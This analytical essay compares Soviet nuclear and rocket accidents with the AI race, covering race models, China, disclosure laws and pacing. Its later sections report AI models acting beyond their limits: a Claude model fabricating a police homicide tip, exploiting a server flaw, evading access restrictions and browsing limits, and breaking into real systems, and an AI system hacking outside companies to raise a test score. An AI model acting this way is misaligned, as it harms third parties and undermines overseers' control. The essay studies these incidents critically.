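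The test is too lenient in one respect, because managers who avoid measuring a hazard, as Mayak's long did at the Techa outfall, leave no proof that they knew about it. The test also covers only single decisions, whereas Bochkareva considers the conditions at Mayak as well as people's choices there. A tight schedule can do harm years later through a cramped design or a missing spare part, even if nobody refuses anything on the day of the accident. The decision of Mayak's managers to do without changing rooms, which is not in the table, easily meets all three conditions.

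We can estimate very roughly how much of the harm falls under the strong cases. The R-16 killed about 90 people and Soyuz 1 killed one. Radiation caused an estimated 80 deaths from solid cancer and 33 from leukemia among the people researchers followed along the Techa and the 1957 fallout trail. The R-16 accounts for a little under half of these roughly 200 deaths, though its share could be anywhere from 30% to 70% because the cancer estimates are uncertain. These figures leave out the 1949 repair, whose victims nobody counted, and the routine exposure of Mayak's workers.

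The shares of harm blamed on different causes don't have to add up to 100%. All 90 victims of the R-16 would probably have survived that day if Nedelin had accepted a delay, and most of the spectators would have survived even with the explosion if he had cleared the pad. The deadline and the broken safety rule were both necessary for the death toll, and Nedelin was largely responsible for each.

### Draining the R-16: one month against 101 days

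Nedelin's decision not to drain the missile failed even by his own measure, which was avoiding delay. *Nedelin Disaster*, a page on the site Aerospaceweb, reports that he refused because draining it would delay the launch by "at least several hours." Boltenko's estimate for KPI of at least a month is more realistic, because the missile would have needed new seals. The shorter estimate would be about right if the crew could have refilled the same missile without replacing them.

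The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. Draining the first one would have taken about 30 days, so refusing to drain it delayed the program by roughly 70 more days. That decision would have broken even only if the second missile had taken more than three months to prepare. This comparison may be slightly unfair to Nedelin, since the second missile would have had the same hidden flaw in its control system unless the engineers found it in time.

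In terms of the schedule alone, though, the gamble was not obviously foolish. If the chance of an explosion was *p*, repairing the fueled missile would have caused an average delay of 101 × *p* days, compared with about 30 days for draining it. These are equal when *p* is 30/101, or about 0.3, so a manager who cared only about the date could have accepted almost a one-in-three chance of an explosion. With 250 people standing nearby, even one chance in a hundred was far too high, but the launch schedule did not account for the danger to them.

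Besides causing delays, the explosion killed the designer of the control system and two of Yangel's deputies, whose experience the program needed. Work on Vostok stopped for more than two weeks, which helped rule out a piloted flight in December. Boltenko writes that the government gave the bereaved families pensions and an apartment in any Soviet city they chose.

Rushing Soyuz 1 was even more counterproductive. Another uncrewed test might have taken two months, while Komarov's death stopped piloted flights for 18. At Mayak, by contrast, harming people delayed the program very little. The reactor ran again after the 1949 repair, and the plant kept working through the cleanup in 1957. Mayak's managers could injure thousands of workers and villagers and still meet their targets, so they had much less reason to slow down than rocket managers, who could lose a launch pad or a year of flights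 by taking risks.

### Would a later bomb have mattered?

The 1949 repair is the strongest argument for speed, because it may have brought the first Soviet bomb forward. We can estimate by how much from Medvedev's production figures. The main mining combine processed 176,000 tonnes of ore in 1947, enough for almost 25 tonnes of uranium metal. It doubled its output in 1948, and by 1950 it was processing more than 600,000 tonnes a year, enough for about 85 tonnes of metal at the same yield. At that rate of growth, it could have supplied a fresh 150-tonne load by about the end of 1950. Imports from Germany and Czechoslovakia might have cut the wait to a year.

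The plant could also have recovered the uranium in the damaged slugs and perhaps made some of it into new ones, though this too would have taken time. Medvedev notes that after chemists had removed the plutonium, the uranium still contained 0.69% uranium-235, the useful isotope, compared with 0.71% in fresh metal.

The safe option might not have delayed the first test at all. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Running at its planned 100 megawatts for five months, it would have made about 13 kilograms, and the first bomb needed about six. But the reactor had kept breaking down, and the chemical plant wasted much of the plutonium. The managers could not be sure they had enough, and they wanted a reserve for more bombs. The delay could therefore have been anywhere from zero to about two years.

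Many people who worked on these programs believed that the country could not risk such a delay. Boltenko opens his account of the R-16 by citing American war plans from 1946 for dropping 50 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, from 1948 for 133 bombs on 70 cities, and from 1949 for 300 bombs on 200 cities. These were contingency plans, and the early ones called for far more bombs than the United States had, which was nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. But the stockpile grew to about 170 in 1949 and 300 in 1950. A Soviet leader who knew even roughly how fast it was growing had reason to think that waiting was dangerous.

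The first Soviet bomb did little to remove that danger. By the end of 1950 the Soviet Union probably had about five bombs and no good way of delivering them to the United States. It could threaten Western Europe, but mainly with its army, which did not depend on the bomb. The United States had not attacked during its four years of nuclear monopoly. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test a bomb in mid-1953, so a test in 1950 or 1951 would still have surprised Washington. The early test also had a disadvantage, because it helped persuade President Truman in January 1950 to order work on the hydrogen bomb.

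A delay of a year or two would probably have made little difference to Soviet security, but we know this partly from hindsight and from American files that Stalin's ministers could not read. They had lived through the surprise German invasion of 1941, so it was reasonable for them to fear another attack more than injuries to some workers.

Some people took the risks willingly. B. V. Brokhovich's *The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov* (1997) opens with an epigraph that calls duty to country and people the highest moral duty. Kurchatov understood the radiation in the reactor hall, so he could decide for himself that the bomb was worth the risk. The crews who followed him didn't know enough to make that decision, and the prisoners among them could hardly refuse.

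Even if the country needed a bomb by 1949, that does not explain why its leaders did not tell the crews about the danger or give the prisoners dosimeters, since both would have taken almost no time. Warning the villagers along the Techa would not have delayed plutonium production either.

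## What do the Soviet cases imply for the race to build AI?

American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and some of the people building it fear that the race will end badly. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had signed a petition for controlling the pace of AI development, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

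We can draw lessons for the AI race from the Soviet programs only if the two races are dangerous for similar reasons. Several theorists have built simple models of why racers neglect safety, and we can check these models against the Soviet record before applying the models or the record to AI.

### Why racing teams cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

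A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success as much as its own when the enmity between them is 0, and no more than a disaster when the enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, their skill can be anything from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start with perfect safety. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth nearly 1 to it and losing is worth 0, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is twice the reduction, so both teams cut safety.

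Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. When both teams have a safety level of 0.5, the gain from cutting safety further equals the loss, so they stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had kept perfect safety.

When nobody knows anyone's skill, the general formula is:

safety = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

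Here µ is the highest possible skill, *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, each team would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it loses less by cutting safety, and the teams cut further. With an enmity of 0.5, winning matters only half as much, and two teams have no reason to cut safety at all. A higher µ means skill matters more than risk-taking, which also makes the race safer.

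The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Highest skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information about skill makes every one of these races more dangerous. If everyone knows every team's skill, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. In the first row, the lead averages one-third, so the winner's safety averages one-third too, and when the teams are nearly level the leader takes almost no precautions. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams know they can win only by taking risks.

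This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes a later model in which a small lead may not decide the race. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may find that they are far apart and so compete less. In that model, making every state's capability public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

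In both models, the information is about capability. Neither gives a reason to hide accidents, which the Soviet government kept secret along with almost everything else.

### A rival that is only a little behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both. A state that is behind may catch up while it waits, or its rival may win first.

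They found that the most dangerous position is often slightly behind the leader. A state far behind usually gives up on taking risks to win, and a state that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. But a state close behind a bitter enemy may be able to win only by cutting corners. That can push the leader to deploy early too, before its rival causes a disaster.

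Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, the states at first hold back from their most powerful versions if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to 16%, both states use those versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises. More enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

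### How well the models fit the Soviet programs

The first years at Mayak fit this pattern well. The Soviet Union was behind a bitter rival, had good physicists and spies, and took great risks with its workers' health. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb after the war, and Hanford used that period to cut its iodine releases.

However, Mayak did not become safer right after the first Soviet bomb test. The worst discharges into the Techa came later, and workers' doses at the radiochemical plant were still rising in 1951. The model can explain this if one successful test did not count as catching up, since the American stockpile was still far larger. But if we are too free to decide when a country has caught up, we could make the model fit almost anything.

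Britain fits the argument of Stafford and colleagues less well. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, because the two countries are friends. But in the 1950s Britain ran the Windscale piles hard to get its own plutonium and tritium after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information. Britain also feared the Soviet Union, so we cannot say how much of the pressure came from wanting to match the United States.

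The R-16 and Soyuz 1 cases differ from the models, in which a team that cuts safety at least improves its chance of winning. Nedelin refused to drain the R-16 because that would have delayed the launch by about a month, which would hardly have changed the balance of missiles between the two countries. He wanted to launch before a holiday. When Komarov flew, American crews were grounded by the Apollo 1 fire and would not fly for another year and a half, so the Soviet Union could have taken two months for another uncrewed test of Soyuz without falling further behind. Both decisions had more to do with pleasing superiors than with the position of the United States.

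The models also treat each team as a single person who suffers from a disaster, but the managers at Mayak got their plutonium even when they harmed thousands of workers and villagers. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which an accident mainly hurts the state that causes it, and found the same patterns. They mention that the American military had more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents at home during the Second World War, while it was rapidly adopting new aircraft. But that version still assumes a state counts its own people's injuries as a loss, and the Soviet state hardly did so for the prisoners at Mayak.

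So the models probably understate the danger when the people in charge can pass the harm on to others, and they don't account for deadlines that serve no purpose in the race. They do explain why two teams can both take risks that neither would take without a rival.

### Is China the new Soviet Union?

Drexel and Kelley (2023) make the best-known argument applying Soviet history to AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They blame the Chernobyl disaster on a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and authoritarian bungling, and argue that AI accidents are most likely to be severe in China for similar reasons.

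Drexel and Kelley claim that the Chinese government suppresses news of disasters, so the public forgets them and never forces officials to improve safety. They call this "disaster amnesia," and think it helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese people expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. They add that a country trying to overtake a leader tends to accept more risk, and that officials who fear for their careers hide bad news. For example, the government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that China was prone to an AI catastrophe much as the Soviet Union had been prone to a nuclear one.

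The Soviet record supports part of this. At Plesetsk, a closed inquiry blamed dead crew members and missed a hardware fault. Nobody outside could challenge its findings, and crews kept fueling rockets. But the United States hid the Green Run for longer than the Soviet Union hid the Mayak explosion, so a free press protects people only from dangers it can discover. The survey is also weak evidence about safety in laboratories, because people whose country has grown rich quickly have other reasons to like new technology, and because the public does not test AI models.

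Drexel and Kelley wrote in 2023, and Chinese attitudes have changed since. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a significant shift over two years in how Chinese AI circles view and discuss safety, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how leading Chinese AI thinkers built their own safety institute. Kelley wondered in the interview whether China's support for international standards was "all for show." That is a fair question, since Soviet officials often ignored their own radiation limits. To answer it, an outsider would need to know whether anyone at a Chinese company can delay a release.

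Drexel and Kelley want to limit China's access to dangerous AI research, and in the interview Drexel welcomed restrictions on selling it advanced chips. If Stafford and colleagues are right, such restrictions make the race safer if they leave China so far behind that it stops taking risks to win, but could make China more reckless if they leave it only a little behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model simply to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

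### American companies race too

In March 2023, two months before Drexel and Kelley's article, their research center said that two American companies, Microsoft and Google, had deployed chatbots hastily (CNAS 2023). It also said that competitive pressure had led technology companies to field unsafe systems. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads the field.

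Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that companies may have to pace development. He said this after an AI system, acting on its own, broke into outside companies' computers while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

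Democratic governments have not consistently pushed the other way. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in a 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of rich democracies. One omission proves little about their laws, but it suggests that these governments had come to find prosperity a more attractive subject.

### Could the race be imaginary?

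Other people draw a warning from the American side of the Cold War, where leaders twice raced against an opponent who was not really racing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Hitler's government had decided in 1942 not to attempt a crash program. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961 it found that the Soviets had only four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans because of this supposed missile gap, later said that his fear had rested on an illusion.

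Soviet secrecy and boasting helped create that illusion. Khrushchev claimed to be turning out missiles like sausages while his engineers needed hours to fuel a single R-7. The American buildup that followed gave him more reason to want the R-16 quickly.

The warning applies less well to the Soviet bomb project, since the United States did have the bomb in 1945. It also applies less well to AI today, because rivals can test the many models that companies release, and several companies in both countries are plainly trying to build better ones. It is still uncertain whether a rival would keep going at full speed if the leader slowed down. American leaders did not know this in 1958 either, and they assumed the worst.

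### What carries over

AI companies choose their own release dates, and a date set to beat a competitor is a political deadline too. These dates are easier to move than Soviet anniversary deadlines because nobody outside the company has ordered them. Haste can also do harm without a set date. UChicago Harris describes a recent economic model of AI companies in which resources used to move faster can't be used for safety. Mayak's managers made that kind of choice when they left changing rooms out of their building plans.

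Safety staff are also in a similar position. Titov, the officer who proposed draining the R-16, belonged to the service whose commander wanted it launched. People who test an AI model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he complained publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. His complaint was about priorities, which is weaker evidence than a record of someone overruling a specific warning. But unlike anyone at Tyuratam, Leike could complain publicly and go to work for a competitor.

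The Soviet programs and the AI race are most alike in how long problems can go unnoticed. Mayak had no radiation meter at the Techa outfall for most of the worst period. AI companies also run systems that do things nobody is watching, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### What does not carry over

Private companies do most of the American work on AI, and Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that many of them compete against each other. An agreement between governments would therefore have to bind more people than Cold War arms control did. Stalin alone could have slowed the Soviet bomb program. No single executive can slow American AI development, although the companies also lack Stalin's power to use prisoners or forbid outsiders to ask questions.

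Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Kurchatov knew roughly how to build a reactor in 1945, but a shortage of uranium slowed him for years. A thief who copies an AI model has the finished product, though running it still takes powerful computers. Drexel and Kelley add that the thief may be able to remove the model's safety features. A careful company's model can therefore cause harm if it is stolen, a risk Mayak did not face.

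Engineers can also test an AI model thousands of times before release and record everything it does, whereas the R-16's crew could not test a membrane without destroying it. Tests help less if a model behaves differently outside them, just as the Soyuz parachutes opened when engineers dropped test capsules from aircraft but failed on Soyuz 1.

The most important difference between the Soviet cases and AI may be how far the harm could spread. The R-16 explosion killed people close to the pad, and even the Mayak explosion left most of the country untouched, so the survivors could investigate and try again. An AI accident that spread through computer networks in many countries might be much harder to contain or learn from. Some people expect AI companies to take safety seriously only after a disaster as shocking as the loss of Challenger, but NASA lost Columbia even after that disaster.

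A disaster on that scale would also hurt the people who caused it, so AI executives have a motive for caution that Mayak's managers lacked. But Nedelin had the same motive, and he still sat beside the missile because he didn't believe it would explode.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying anything, but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone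 who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The police filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic told the public on 9 October, 83 days after the event.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, notified the agencies, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

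A more serious set of incidents took even longer to find. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which had happened in January. Staff came across the missing records only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

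Anthropic then searched 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough by Soviet standards, but the company was investigating itself with the help of the model under suspicion.

These incidents hurt nobody, as far as we know, so we can learn more from them about detection and disclosure than about danger. Anthropic reported them within months, while the Soviet government took 29 years to admit the R-16 explosion. Anthropic's delay was mainly in noticing the incidents. While preparing records for an outsider, the company also found something its own search had missed, which is good evidence for giving outsiders access. We know about these cases because Anthropic published them, so they don't show that it is more careless than competitors who have published less.

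### Laws on reporting and audits

Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some of their problems to outsiders. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

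These laws would have been unthinkable in the Soviet nuclear program, where Stalin's order of August 1945 forbade outsiders even to ask for information. They should make it harder for a company to hide a serious accident. They will help less with accidents the company has not noticed, because it cannot report those within 72 hours or 15 days. The false police tip probably would not count as a critical incident anyway.

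Audits may help more, since an auditor can ask whether a company is looking in the right places. An auditor at Mayak in 1950 would presumably have asked why there was no meter at the outfall. But neither a report nor an audit by itself lets anyone stop a launch. General Gerchik knew about the leak and the electrical faults in the R-16, but he had no power over Nedelin. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also small, at 0.2% of that revenue.

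In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes stronger federal rules, including risk assessments, tests, audits, and limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. He also wants outside evaluators to work within each company with employee-like access, which Anthropic has begun to allow. These evaluators would learn of dangers early, but someone would still have to act on what they found.

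### A delay of six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and a better-behaved model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

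The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a certain level of capability. The delay may do very little to pace AI development in this sense, because it binds Anthropic but not its competitors.

Even if the delay barely changes when the industry builds dangerous AI, it could make Anthropic's own model safer. If the company uses the six weeks to fix its security, it may also prevent a theft. One more uncrewed Soyuz flight would not have slowed the space race much either, but it would probably have saved Komarov.

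The decision also differs from the Soviet cases because Anthropic acted before anything had gone badly wrong with the new model. However, outsiders cannot easily check what a company does with the time it gains. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about earlier slowdowns in Fortune (2026), calling them a good first step but wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was sincere and thought Amodei wanted to go at full speed.

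### Would slowing down help the least careful rival?

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a careful company can do more good by leading the field, where others copy its practices. Fudan University summarizes a related argument that if a single laboratory paused, it would fall behind without making the world safer, because its competitors would carry on.

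The argument is sound in principle, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner's precautions count. How much it justifies depends on each company's chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of finishing first and would then cause a disaster 10% of the time. A careless rival has a 20% chance of finishing first and would then cause one 30% of the time. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the careful company slows down and halves its own risk to 5%, the overall risk falls as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 36%.

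In this example, the company has a good deal of its lead to spare. A six-week delay seems unlikely to use that up if the Chinese company is 6 to 12 months behind. It could easily let another American company move ahead, but that matters less if the other company is about as careful. People who use this argument against slowing down therefore need to show that their rival is both close and much more reckless. Drexel and Kelley try to show that China is reckless, but they wrote when its companies were further from the lead and had said less about safety.

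Each side can also make the same argument about the other. Stalin's ministers feared an American nuclear monopoly and could not have known that a later Soviet bomb would probably have made little difference. AI companies cannot be sure how much a delay would hurt them either.

Coordination would weaken the argument, because a company that slows down along with its rivals does not lose its place. In 2026 the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It could help the two governments warn each other about accidents, but a slowdown would also need a way for each to check that the other had slowed.

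Many precautions, like warning the villagers along the Techa River, cause almost no delay, so fear of a rival is no reason to skip them. An AI company can search its records for unintended actions, tell the people affected, and publish what it finds while its researchers keep working on the next model.
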